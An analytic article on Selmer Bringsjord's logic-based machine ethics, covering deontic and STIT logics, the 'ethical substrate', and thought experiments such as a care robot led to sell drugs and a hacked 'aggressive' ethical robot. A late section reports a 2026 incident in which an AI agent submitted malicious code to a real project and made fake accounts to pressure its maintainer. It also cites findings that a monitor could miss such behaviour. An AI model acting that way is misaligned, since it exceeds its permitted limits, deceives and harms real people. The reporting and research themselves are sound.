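# Selmer Bringsjord on the danger of rule-following robots without ethical reasoning

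## Bringsjord, machine ethics and the logic of obligation

Selmer Bringsjord (born 1958) is a philosopher and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, where he directs the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning Laboratory. He argues that powerful autonomous robots will do terrible harm if they can only obey rules and cannot reason about what is right. He proposes letting a robot act only when a formal proof shows that an ethical code chosen by humans permits the act. He belongs to the logicist school of AI, whose members build intelligent machines from explicit statements and proofs, whereas most of the field now relies on numerical patterns learned from data.

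Bringsjord came to AI from philosophy. He earned his doctorate at Brown University in 1987 under Roderick Chisholm, who had done important work on the logic of obligation. His thesis, *The Failure of Computationalism*, argued against the idea that the mind is a kind of computer. He has continued to deny that a robot can be a person, which makes him an unusual advocate of ethical reasoning in machines.

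### Joy's warning and the new field

Bringsjord set out to answer a forecast by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist at the time. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanoscale machines differ from earlier dangerous technologies because they can copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control." Joy also reprinted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. To his discomfort, he saw some merit in it. In Kaczynski's scenario, people leave more and more decisions to machines because the machines make better ones, until society depends on them so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. This happens without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it.

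In slides for a 2006 talk, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord summarized Joy's answer to the question of how we can ensure that robots behave ethically as "We can't." Bringsjord thinks Joy's reasoning fails, and that people have more to fear from what other people may do with robots than from the robots themselves. But he still takes the danger from robots seriously, warning in the slides that if the robots that work in hospitals, in police forces and on battlefields behave immorally, "we are killed, or worse." A later lecture by Bringsjord and Giancola, *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (2019), expresses the worry as a formula: an agent that is powerful, autonomous and intelligent is dangerous.

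Bringsjord asks a narrower question than Joy does, which is whether each of a robot's actions conforms to a code. In Kaczynski's scenario, every machine might always pass that test, and people would still become unable to turn the machines off. Proving that an act is permissible therefore addresses the fear that robots will misbehave, but hardly addresses the fear that people will come to depend on robots.

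Machine ethics, the attempt to build moral constraints into machines, was just becoming a field in 2005, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a symposium on it that brought together computer scientists and philosophers. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *The status of machine ethics*, described the field's ultimate goal as creating an ethical machine. The symposium's contributors disagreed about what such a machine would look like. The papers listed in AAAI (2005) include one on a mobile robot that runs on utilitarian principles, a comparison of "bottom-up" and "top-down" models of moral thinking, one on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and two from Bringsjord's laboratory, one replying to Joy and one on mechanised logic.

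A year later, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) gave the fullest early statement of the logical approach in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*. They saw no reason why engineers could not rule out the doomsday scenarios in advance. The paper is more careful than the slides from a talk that same year, which called logic "our only hope". In the paper, they allowed that some other approach might succeed, though they did not see one.

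### From English to proof

Asimov's three laws of robotics, which he introduced in a 1942 short story, are an ethical code written in ordinary language rather than formal logic. A robot may not harm a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the first two.

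A person more or less understands these laws, but applying them to particular cases is harder. The first law does not settle whether a surgeon's incision, which injures the patient but may save the patient's life, counts as harm. Nor does it settle how far a robot must go to avoid "letting" someone come to harm. Bringsjord and colleagues gave a blunter reason for translating such codes, which was that machines could not work directly with natural language and would not be able to for the foreseeable future. That claim is now out of date, since language models take instructions in plain English. The codes still need a precise form, because a proof needs sentences whose meaning is fixed exactly, and "harm" in ordinary English has no such meaning.

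A proof, in the logician's sense, starts from premises and reaches a conclusion by steps, each of which a stated rule allows. The 2006 paper gives a toy example. Take two premises:

- Mary loves Tom.
- For all x and y, if x loves y, then y loves x.

Substituting Mary for x and Tom for y turns the second premise into "if Mary loves Tom, then Tom loves Mary". The first premise is that Mary loves Tom, so Tom loves Mary. This last step uses modus ponens, the rule that allows us to infer Q from P and "if P then Q". A computer can check each step without any information about love. Logicians write Φ ⊢ P when P is provable from a set of premises Φ. To show that P is *not* provable from Φ, they look for a counter-model, a possible situation in which every sentence in Φ is true and P is false. Without the second premise, for instance, a situation in which Mary loves Tom but he doesn't love her is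 a counter-model.

For a robot, Φ would contain the ethical code, general truths (about time, say) and facts about the place where it works. The proof guarantees the conclusion only if those premises are true. Bringsjord and colleagues also wanted proofs that a human overseer could follow, so they chose natural deduction, which resembles the way mathematicians argue. Many automated provers use another method, but few people can read the proofs it produces.

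### Obligatory, permitted, forbidden

Deontic logic adds symbols for moral words, and one symbol is enough to begin with. Write ○P for "it ought to be that P", and ¬ for "not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces the usual definitions of the other words back as far as William of Ockham:

- P is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory: ○¬P.
- P is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory: ¬○¬P.

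Giving a patient a drug is permitted if and only if there is no obligation to withhold it. If there is also no obligation to give it, giving it is optional. Every action falls into exactly one of three classes: obligatory, optional or forbidden.

These definitions are tidy, but they can cause some trouble for a machine that has to prove things. Suppose a hospital's code does not mention a new drug. By the definitions, giving the drug is either forbidden or permitted, but a program cannot prove either from the code. Failing to find a prohibition does not prove permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that a legislature may never have addressed some practice, and that the simplest deontic logic has no way to record this gap.

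That simplest system is standard deontic logic, or SDL. It has two rules of inference:

- **Modus ponens.** From P and P → Q ("if P then Q"), infer Q.
- **Necessitation.** If P is a theorem, then so is ○P.

Under the second rule, whatever logic alone can prove, such as "either it is raining or it is not", ought to be the case. If the rule applied to all facts, a robbery listed among them would become a robbery that ought to have happened. Even with the restriction, the rule has the odd result that something is always obligatory, if only a triviality. Logicians keep it mostly because it makes the system convenient to study.

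SDL also has three axioms, or strictly three patterns of axiom:

- **A1.** Every tautology, that is, every formula that is true by its form alone.
- **A2.** ○(P → Q) → (○P → ○Q). Suppose it ought to be that if the surgeon operates, the patient is told. If it also ought to be that the surgeon operates, then it ought to be that the patient is told.
- **A3.** ○P → ¬○¬P. If something ought to be, then its opposite is not also something that ought to be.

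We can picture this as a set of acceptable worlds, the ways things could go in which every obligation is met. Something is obligatory if it holds in all of them, permitted if it holds in at least one, and forbidden if it holds in none. A3 then amounts to assuming that at least one acceptable world exists.

Philosophers dispute each of the specifically moral principles here. A3 rules out real dilemmas. If I promise one friend to meet Jones now and promise another not to, SDL can only treat my two obligations as a contradiction. Alf Ross pointed out in 1941 that the other principles have a strange consequence. "If the letter is posted, then it is posted or burned" is a tautology, so by necessitation this conditional ought to be true. By A2, if the letter ought to be posted, then it ought to be posted or burned. A clerk who ought to post the letter but burns it has therefore still done something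 that ought to be done.

### Who must act

A more basic difficulty for robots is that ○P does not specify who must act. Suppose two robots are on a ward with a patient who ought to receive one dose of morphine. It would be as bad for both robots to give the dose as for neither to give it, but SDL can express only that the patient ought to receive it, not which robot has to give it.

An obvious repair, which Bringsjord and colleagues expressly reject for robots, is to add an operator for action and keep the old "ought". If ΔₐP means "agent *a* sees to it that P", then "*a* ought to bring about P" becomes ○ΔₐP, "it ought to be that *a* sees to it that P". This is the Meinong–Chisholm analysis, named partly after Bringsjord's supervisor, Chisholm.

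The philosopher John Horty gave the best-known argument against the view that a person ought to do something whenever it ought to be that they do it. Suppose someone with five dollars can either gamble, ending up with ten dollars or nothing, or refrain and keep the five. If more money is better, the best possible outcome is the one with ten dollars, which requires gambling. On the standard reading of "ought to be", it therefore ought to be that the person gambles. But nobody would conclude that the person ought to gamble. The analysis considers only the best outcome and ignores the risk, which could be dangerous in a machine that handles life support. Critics have replied that a different account of "ought to be" might avoid the problem, and that similar puzzles arise where no agent is involved.

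Horty's own logic assigns obligations directly to agents through a second operator, ⊗ₐP, which means "agent *a* ought to see to it that P". Its truth depends on how the agent's options compare. Roughly, one option beats another when it does at least as well however the things outside the agent's control turn out. Gambling does better than refraining if the bet wins and worse if it loses, so neither option beats the other and no obligation follows. Logicians call systems of this family STIT logics, for "seeing to it that". Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, explain the first operator with a trip to a concert. I cannot settle whether my friends come along, but if I see to it that I go, I narrow down what can happen next by ruling out every future in which I stay at home.

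With these operators Bringsjord and colleagues could sketch what the core of Asimov's first law would look like:

∀x∀y∀p ((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → ⊗ₓ¬p))

For any robot x, any human y and any state of affairs p, if p is injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that p does not obtain. They offered this only as the sort of formula required, and noted that it needs a more expressive logic than the one they used. Taken literally, it obliges every robot to prevent every injury to every human, including injuries that no robot could prevent. van Berkel and Lyon (2026), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, observe that the principle "ought implies can" is central to existing deontic STIT logics, though philosophers read it in several ways. On the plain reading, the formula is false if even one patient suffers an injury that some robot could not have stopped.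 The English sentence has the same problem in the words "through inaction", though it is easy to miss there.

Horty's "ought" still obeys much the same formal principles as SDL's, so Ross's argument about the letter also applies to it. Horty's logic also took time to automate. In 2004 Yuko Murakami gave it a complete set of axioms and showed that a mechanical procedure can decide whether any given formula is a theorem. Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello encoded a proof system for it in 2005, which let a computer check proofs. Lyon and van Berkel point out that this early work provided neither a proof search guaranteed to finish nor an explanation when no proof was found. Their own paper supplied both nineteen years later.

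### Correct conduct without moral agency

The formula ⊗ₐP, with a robot in the place of *a*, means that the robot ought to do something, and one may doubt that this makes sense. Ron Chrisley, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, raised this doubt in a talk called "Against Ethical Robots", whose abstract appears in Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Ron Chrisley* (2020). He argued that AI systems will not, for the foreseeable future, be the kinds of things that can have obligations or permissions. A system that reasons about its own obligations is therefore no solution, because it reasons about something that does not exist. Chrisley rejects deliberation about the machine's own duties, but he still thinks an ethically built system must do more than turn inputs into outputs, and needs some deliberative structure so that it would respond properly across the many situations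 it might have faced.

Bringsjord agrees with more of this than his titles suggest. In a paper reproduced in slides by Bringsjord and Giancola, he holds that robots cannot be persons, because a person must have subjective awareness, and he invites readers who disagree to take the claim as a working assumption. In the 2006 paper, a robot is ethically correct if its conduct conforms to the code its overseers selected. It need not understand the code, care about it or deserve blame for breaking it. Bringsjord is asking for what James Moor, a philosopher who also contributed to the 2005 symposium, called explicit ethical agents, which can process moral considerations and act on the result. Moor distinguished these from full ethical agents, which also have consciousness and free will.

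The formulas can naturally be read as reports of what a code requires, which fits this modest aim. A parking official who tells a driver "you may park here for an hour" grants a permission, while a passer-by who says the same words only reports one. Read as a report, ⊗ₐP means that according to the code, robot *a* is to see to it that P. This can be true even if the robot has no duties, much as a building regulation can require a door to open outwards. The proofs remain valid, and the people who chose the code remain responsible.

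I think this answers Chrisley's objection to the logic, but he still has a good point about what goes into the code. Many human permissions depend on facts about the person who holds them. A soldier may kill in self-defence partly because the soldier's own life matters. If robots are not persons, as Bringsjord insists, this reason does not apply to a battlefield robot, and overseers who copied the soldier's rule into its code would be permitting it to kill without that justification.

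## How a robot can obey its rules and still do serious harm

On 9 March 2009 Bringsjord gave a talk called "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us All" at AGI-09's *The Future of AI*, a workshop attached to a conference on artificial general intelligence. In 2014 he told the reporter Sharon Gaudin, whose interview appeared as CIO's *AI researcher says amoral robots pose a danger to humanity*, that if people totally ignored the problem "we would cease to exist." He has made the argument behind these warnings in pieces, over more than a decade. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

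1. An agent that is powerful, autonomous and intelligent is dangerous.
2. Shallow rules, which block only obviously harmful acts, do not remove the danger.
3. So engineers must build ethical reasoning into the robot itself.

The third step follows only if people are going to build such robots anyway and ethical reasoning would work where shallow rules fail.

### Powerful, autonomous and intelligent

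The first premise comes from the 2019 lecture, in which Bringsjord and Giancola call it the PAID problem. They write it as an equation that covers every agent x:

Powerful(x) + Autonomous(x) + Intelligent(x) = Dangerous(x)/Destroy_Us

A second formula compares the utility of an AI's actions with a positive and a negative threshold, presumably to set how much good or harm the AI must be able to do. The next slide reads "We're in very deep trouble."

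This is an assertion without an argument, and the slash in the equation combines two meanings of "dangerous." If the word means *able* to do great harm, the premise is close to true by definition, but it doesn't follow that anyone will come to harm. If it means *likely* to destroy us, the premise is false, because it covers every agent, including surgeons, most of whom are powerful, autonomous and intelligent but pose no such threat. The equation leaves out dispositions, which distinguish a surgeon from a poisoner with the same skills. Taken literally, it would count even Bringsjord's own remedy as dangerous, since an ethically correct robot is still powerful, autonomous and intelligent.

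He must mean that such an agent is dangerous *unless* something reliably keeps its conduct within bounds. That is much more plausible, since builders cannot foresee every situation a robot will meet, and a mistake does more harm when the robot is more capable.

In 2014 it was fair to call the warning early. Gaudin pointed out that a recent contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, had shown how much human control robots still needed. Conscious Entities' *Disobedience and ethical robots*, a blog post replying to Bringsjord, called such worries premature because real robots were nowhere near autonomous enough for them to matter. That objection is much weaker now, at least for software, because in July 2026 an AI agent working on its own tried to trick real people into running malicious code.

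### Rules all the way down

In the same post, the blogger describes a harder problem, which is how to program a robot to disobey. We want a military drone to disobey and hold its fire when its instructions are wrong. But programming a robot means giving it rules, and a robot that follows rules about when to disobey is still following rules. The blogger suspects that real disobedience would require something like free will, and wonders whether an elaborate set of safeguards might work instead.

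Bringsjord can accept the safeguards, since he asks only for correct conduct. The robots he wants also follow rules at every level, but they work out what all their rules and facts imply in combination. A rule-bound robot checks each rule or each component alone, so it makes the kind of mistake that pharmacy software might make if it confirmed that each of two drugs is safe for a patient but failed to detect that the two are lethal together.

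In *Piagetian Roboethics via Category Theory* (2011), Bringsjord went further and proposed robots that reason "over, rather than merely in, logical systems." Besides deriving conclusions from a system's axioms, such a robot would study the systems themselves, for example by asking whether a code of conduct contradicts itself or how one code translates into another. He took the idea from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that sophisticated human thinking goes beyond reasoning within a single logical system. To translate between codes, he used category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects and the arrows between them, because it describes mappings that preserve structure.

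He offered this as an approach, not a finished result. A machine that reasons over its code is still running a program, so it has no free will in the blogger's sense. But it could discover that its code both requires and forbids firing the missiles. If the code required the launch and nothing in it conflicted with that, the robot would find no fault.

### The care robot that sells drugs

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) illustrate the danger in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* with a story set in 2084. A healthcare company finds that its robots' lack of empathy is shortening patients' lives and hurting profits, so it buys an empathy module called COLT. One robot is nursing a historian with terminal leukemia, whose six-year-old daughter will probably end up on the streets when he dies. The robot finds, among his things, an old television drama in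 which a chemistry teacher with cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. COLT concludes that this is the right course and instructs the robot to do the same. The robot's operating system has rules against obvious and immediate harm, such as firing a loaded gun at someone, but making a drug breaks none of them.

The formal version is simpler. A robot has a poor patient, the COLT module, and a second module, GEN, that gathers information. Between them they supply eight premises:

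| Source | Premise |
|---|---|
| COLT | 1. The robot ought to take care of the patient's needs. |
| GEN | 2. The patient needs money. |
| GEN | 3. The robot has no other, legal activity open to it. |
| Robot's knowledge | 4. If the robot takes care of the patient's needs, and the patient needs money, the robot gives the patient money. |
| Robot's knowledge | 5. If it gives money, it has money. |
| Robot's knowledge | 6. If it has money, it sells drugs or does some other, legal activity. |
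| Robot's knowledge | 7. If it sells drugs, it commits an illegal act. |
| Designers | 8. Illegal acts are forbidden. |

Suppose the robot does its duty under premise 1. It then gives the patient money (premises 2 and 4), so it has money to give (premise 5). It gets that money from selling drugs or from a legal activity (premise 6), and premise 3 rules out the legal activity. So the robot sells drugs, which is illegal (premise 7) and forbidden (premise 8).

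Neither module looks bad alone. COLT adds a kindly duty but no information that the patient is poor, and GEN adds two facts but no duties or prohibitions that could clash. The conflict appears only when the robot combines everything, including its designers' ban, and checks whether the whole set leads to a contradiction. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran this check with SNARK, an automated theorem prover, which found the contradiction. They also remark that the 2006 paper by Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello used a local check instead, so Bringsjord is correcting his own earlier method.

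The derivation has a small gap in standard deontic logic (SDL), which the two authors use for the illustration while calling it problematic. In SDL, a forbidden act that happens is a violation, which a logic of obligation must allow for, and not a contradiction. A contradiction arises only if the robot both ought to commit an illegal act and ought not to, so the derivation must carry the "ought" in premise 1 through the later premises to an obligation to sell drugs. But SDL's rule of necessitation applies only to theorems, and premises 4 to 7 are facts about one robot's circumstances. A sounder version would hold fixed the facts that the robot cannot change and derive what its duty requires given those facts. For their real systems, the authors use a richer logic with conditional obligations.

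In a more troubling case, described in a footnote to the story, COLT might get around the ban on methamphetamine by inventing an equally addictive drug that no law yet covers. Premise 7 would not hold for the new drug, so the prover would find no conflict. Combining principles reveals conflicts among them, but it cannot supply a principle that the designers left out.

### The ethical substrate

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's remedy is the ethical substrate, a layer of ethical reasoning between a robot's sensors and motors and all of its higher-level software. The substrate must approve every action the robot plans, including those that result from newly installed modules. Each module comes with a description of what it treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden, and of the knowledge it contains. Its makers may build it to work however they like, even by "throwing darts at a wall", as long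 as it has this description. The substrate combines the descriptions with the robot's own principles and checks for contradictions.

If a new module causes the contradiction, the substrate can block its installation. Otherwise it can attempt a repair. It isolates a minimal set of premises that produces the conflict, finds the fewest changes that would restore consistency, and passes those changes back into the modules. Computer scientists have used similar methods on databases with contradictory entries.

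A database method is a strange guide to ethics, though, because it counts changes without considering what they are. In the drug example, the robot could restore consistency with a single change, by deleting either the ban on illegal acts or the fact that the patient needs money. A safe repair would have to protect both the designers' prohibitions and the robot's observations, so somebody has to rank the premises beforehand.

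The two authors put the substrate in the operating system so that nobody can easily remove it. They imagine terrorists who steal a NATO robot with excellent ethical software, remove the software and keep the robot. They compare such removable software to a car's speed limiter, which many owners can disable without making the car harder to drive. When they wrote, their laboratory had no access to the operating systems of medical or military robots. The system they were building fell short of their own requirement, because the robot consulted its ethical layers only in situations it had already classed as ethically charged. That restriction makes some practical sense. Bringsjord told Gaudin that nobody wants a robot that never washes the dishes because it is wondering whether an ethical decision is involved.

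### Turning an ethical robot against its user

The terrorists in the NATO story remove the robot's ethics, but changing them may be easier, as Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) showed in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with two small humanoid robots. One stood in for a person playing a guessing game with two spots on the floor, one correct and the other carrying a penalty. The second robot had the answer and acted as the assistant. About once a second it compared five actions (doing nothing, walking to either spot, or pointing to either spot), predicted where each robot would end up, and gave each a score, *q*, that rose with its distance from the wrong spot.

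The three experiments differed in a single line of code. An earlier version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), gives the formulas:

- **Ethical:** *q* = *q*(human). The assistant pointed out the right spot when the human headed for the wrong one, and otherwise left the human alone.
- **Competitive:** *q* = *q*(robot). The assistant went to the right spot itself, sometimes blocking the human's way.
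- **Aggressive:** *q* = −*q*(human). The assistant pointed the human away from the right spot, and did nothing when the human was already going wrong.

In 2016 Vanderelst and Winfield still favoured building ethical robots, with laws to prevent misuse. By 2018 they had "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars, because someone might hack a whole fleet. They considered encrypting the ethical rules, or having each robot check its rules against a secure server, but expected determined attackers to steal the keys.

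The substrate only partly answers them. Putting it in the operating system makes tampering harder, and the contradiction check would catch some clumsy edits. Reversing one principle out of many will probably create a conflict with the rest, whereas reversing the sign of the single number a robot maximizes creates no conflict. But if an attacker replaces the whole code with a consistent, wicked one, the robot will correctly prove that its wicked acts conform to its code. A dishonest manufacturer could install such a code without hacking anything.

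Vanderelst and Winfield's conclusion is also stronger than their evidence. The aggressive robot could do harm because it could predict what the human would do, and a driverless car has to predict what pedestrians will do whether or not it has an ethical layer. They argue that explicit ethical rules make a robot uniquely vulnerable because the rules concentrate control of its behaviour in a few places. They may be right, but they never compared their assistant with a robot that could predict equally well but had no ethical layer.

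### An agent that knew better when asked

The best-documented recent case involved software rather than a robot, and there was no hacker. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

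The circumstances resemble those in the drug example. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the model's task appear impossible within the permitted limits, and the model found a solution outside them. The faulty prompt cannot be the full explanation, because the model also broke the limits in runs where it had the instructions it needed. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off, and they had not told the model to avoid deceiving people.

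Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later replayed the incident in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about the attack. When asked, after about four edits, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When left to carry on, it attacked in every sample, even after sixteen edits. Five of the six other models compared showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions.

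So the model could make the ethical judgement but did not reliably act on it. Across the models, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When Mythos 5 did consider such harm, it often reached the convenient answer by bad inference. For instance, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Anthropic reviewed similar incidents and identified the recurring faults as biased reasoning and recklessness.

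In a paper reproduced in the 2019 slides, Bringsjord and his colleagues warn of robots with *akrasia*, or weakness of will. An akratic agent believes that it ought to do one thing, but a contrary desire overrides that belief when it acts. Mythos 5 comes close to this description in the replays, but in the original incident it described the maintainer as simulated in its reasoning. If it was acting on that belief, it did not think it was doing wrong, and its fault lay in how it had arrived at the belief.

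A substrate that had to approve every action would have forced an answer to the question that the model tended to skip, which counts in Bringsjord's favour. But in the drug example the substrate takes its facts from the robot's modules. If Mythos 5 had supplied the premise "the maintainer is simulated", even a flawless prover could have approved the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues report a similar weakness in one of Anthropic's monitors, which would probably have missed the model's behaviour in another incident because the model's invalid reasoning would have made it seem justified. The substrate would need facts from a source that the agent could not influence, such as a fixed list of the systems the agent was allowed to touch.

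But with such a list, an ordinary network block would have stopped the attack without any ethical reasoning. The institute is now adding finer network controls and live monitoring. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the sixteen edits, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 samples, so even a blunt instruction worked better than evidence of harm. These results count against the second premise of Bringsjord's argument, at least for this incident, since a shallow rule would have worked and nobody had put one in place. A care robot's access is harder to restrict, because the robot cannot do its job without contact with the people it might harm.

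## Acting only on what can be proved permissible

In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues proposed a way to control each action of a robot that has to work close to the people it might harm. The method has six steps:

1. People choose an ethical code, C. Any ethical theory will do, and a hospital could even mix them, with utilitarian reasoning for doses of painkillers and strict duties for mercy killing. C also needs specific rules that classify medical procedures as obligatory, permitted or forbidden in a given context.
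2. Logicians translate C into a formal logic.
3. They add general truths with no ethical content, about such things as time, events and actions. One might be that if noon is later than ten and ten is later than eight, noon is later than eight.
4. They add facts about the workplace, such as the hospital's floor plan.
5. Before each meaningful action, the robot looks for a proof from all these premises that the action is permissible. If it finds one, it may act.
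6. If automated reasoning gives no verdict, the robot stops and people decide, using interactive software that lets them put questions to theorem provers and reason about the answers.

A robot can hurt a patient by doing nothing, so stopping is not always a safe default. For example, if it stops on its way to deliver pain medication, the patient gets the medication late.

The proofs are supposed to establish two conditions:

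- Robots take only permissible actions.
- Robots perform every relevant action that is obligatory for them, subject to ties and conflicts among the available actions.

Checking each planned action can satisfy only the first condition. To meet its obligations, a robot must also work out what it ought to do and then do it.

### Why proof rather than testing

Bringsjord and colleagues gave three reasons for using logic. First, ethicists since Aristotle have stated their theories in sentences and argued from them, so logic suits ethics as ethicists already write it. Even utilitarians, who attach numbers to outcomes, state their conclusions about what someone ought to do in sentences. Second, computer science grew out of logic and has used it successfully ever since. The third reason, trust, matters most for a hospital.

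A robot that gives ten thousand correct doses in trials could still give a fatal one next, perhaps because the patient has a combination of illnesses that never came up. As Bringsjord put it in his slides, "Enumerative induction will get us killed." A proof covers every case that fits its premises, including cases nobody thought to try.

Somebody still has to establish the premises. A proof that a dose is permissible may assume that the patient has a certain weight and that the pump delivers what the robot orders. Only measurement and testing can support these assumptions, so a hospital that relied on proof would still need trials.

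### Two robots in intensive care

Bringsjord and colleagues illustrated the method with an intensive care unit in 2020, then fourteen years in the future. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but should come off it gradually as her strength returns. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but suffers extreme pain that only a very costly drug controls. The example considers two actions:

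- **term:** R1 ends H1's life support without human authorization, to obtain organs for five people who will soon die without them.
- **delay:** R2 delays H2's pain medication to save money for a struggling hospital.

In Horty's notation, ⊗₁ marks what R1 ought to see to and Δ₁ marks what it does see to. The symbols ⊗₂ and Δ₂ do the same for R2. The four candidate codes are J, a harsh utilitarian code; O, which is closer to common sense; and a starred version of each that extends it to the other robot.

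| Code | What follows if the code is in force | In words |
|---|---|---|
| J | ⊗₁term | R1 ought to end life support. |
| O | ⊗₂¬delay | R2 ought to give the medication on time. |
| J* | J, and ⊗₂delay | As J, and R2 ought to delay the medication. |
| O* | O, and ⊗₁¬term | As O, and R1 ought to keep life support on. |

People then rank the four possible outcomes. Bringsjord and colleagues used symbols instead of numbers to avoid suggesting that the ranking must measure utility.

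| R1 | R2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps life support on | Gives medication | +!! (best) |
| Keeps life support on | Delays medication | − (bad) |
| Ends life support | Gives medication | −! (very bad) |
| Ends life support | Delays medication | −!! (worst) |

The last component is an assumption about what they call stringent obligations. For either robot, ⊗(⊗P) → ΔP. That is, if the robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that P, then it does see to it that P.

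The prover now takes each code in turn and looks for a proof of the best outcome. Under J, R1 ends life support, so the best outcome is out of reach. Under J*, the robots bring about the worst one. Code O makes R2 give the medication but contains no rule for R1, so the best outcome is possible but not provable. Only O* passes:

1. O* includes O, so R2 ought not to delay: ⊗₂¬delay.
2. O* also gives ⊗₁¬term.
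3. If the robots fulfil these obligations, then Δ₁¬term and Δ₂¬delay.
4. By the ranking, the outcome is +!!.

### What the hospital proof assumes

The proof identifies which of the four codes guarantees the outcome that people have already marked as best. It depends heavily on their ranking of outcomes and on a key assumption. Murakami (2007), discussing the example in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel*, lists the ranking as an input and notes that the assumption is also coded in.

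The ranking leaves out the five people waiting for organs. Someone who cared only about saving as many lives and as much money as possible could mark the bottom row of the table +!!, and the same prover would then select J*. The logic can only show what follows from each code and ranking, so it cannot show that this person is wrong.

The assumption about stringent obligations amounts to saying that the robots do everything they ought to do, because every obligation is stringent in Horty's logic, which the example uses. In that logic, whether a robot has an obligation at a given moment does not depend on what anyone then chooses to do. The logic also treats whatever is already settled as something the agent ought to see to, much as standard deontic logic (SDL) makes every logical truth obligatory. The example therefore assumes the condition about fulfilling obligations, which the method was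 supposed to secure. It shows that O* is a good enough code for robots that obey it, but whether a particular robot will obey it depends on its software and hardware.

The example makes the method look weaker than it is in one respect, because the query leaves out the rule that a robot acts only if it can prove the action is permissible. Code O fails the test because it contains no rule for R1. But a robot that followed the method under code O could not prove that ending life support was permissible, so it would leave the machine running and call for a human.

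Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, independently re-encoded the example in SDL and ran it on a prover called Hyper. They made the ranking hold in every acceptable world and checked whether the best outcome could fail in any of them. Only O* guaranteed the best outcome. Hyper took about 2.6 seconds, with 0.05 seconds spent on the proof and the rest on translation.

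This confirms the original result, but Furbach and colleagues did not need to assume that robots fulfil their obligations, because they considered only worlds in which everyone does. They proved that under O* the best outcome *ought* to come about, which is weaker than proving that it will.

### When a human breaks a duty

Bringsjord and colleagues closed their paper with three difficulties for their own method. The most interesting one logically is that even if robots never fail in their duties, the people who work with them will. They illustrated it with a paradox that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963, here about a surgeon called Jones:

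1. ○s. It ought to be that Jones performs life-saving surgery.
2. ○(s → t). It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient he is going to.
3. ¬s → ○¬t. If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient he is going to.
4. ¬s. He does not perform it.

Line 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises only because someone has broken another duty. Nothing about the situation is impossible, and Bringsjord and colleagues were willing to bet that it had happened in some hospital. Yet SDL derives a contradiction from it:

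- Axiom A2 turns line 2 into ○s → ○t. With line 1, this gives ○t, so Jones ought to tell the patient.
- Lines 3 and 4 give ○¬t, so Jones ought not to tell the patient.
- By axiom A3, ○t rules out ○¬t.

This contradiction is dangerous for a robot that acts on proofs, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Once Jones failed to operate, a robot with these four premises could prove that any action was permissible, including ending H1's life support. The ethical substrate that Bringsjord later proposed would detect the contradiction, but would treat an ordinary human lapse as a fault in the premises.

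Rewording the premises does not help much. If line 3 becomes ○(¬s → ¬t), the contradiction disappears, but the new line already follows from line 1. Line 1 also implies ○(¬s → t), meaning that Jones ought to announce the surgery if he is *not* going to perform it. If line 2 becomes s → ○t, it follows from line 4 alone, because an "if" sentence with a false first half counts as true. Furbach and colleagues found the same pattern in a similar case about punishing a thief. Of three standard translations into SDL, one was inconsistent and each of the others contained a redundant line.

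The reply in 2006 was that other deontic logics can handle such cases and that work on mechanizing them was under way. These logics typically use a conditional "ought", which makes it consistent to hold that Jones does not promise to operate in the best situations where he does not operate, and that in the best situations overall he operates and tells the patient so. Bringsjord built conditional obligation into his later logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus. In *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) ran several richer deontic logics on general-purpose provers and applied one to contrary-to-duty reasoning under the European Union's data protection law. The paradox is therefore a strong objection to running a robot on SDL, but not to using logic in general.

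### The cost of finding a proof

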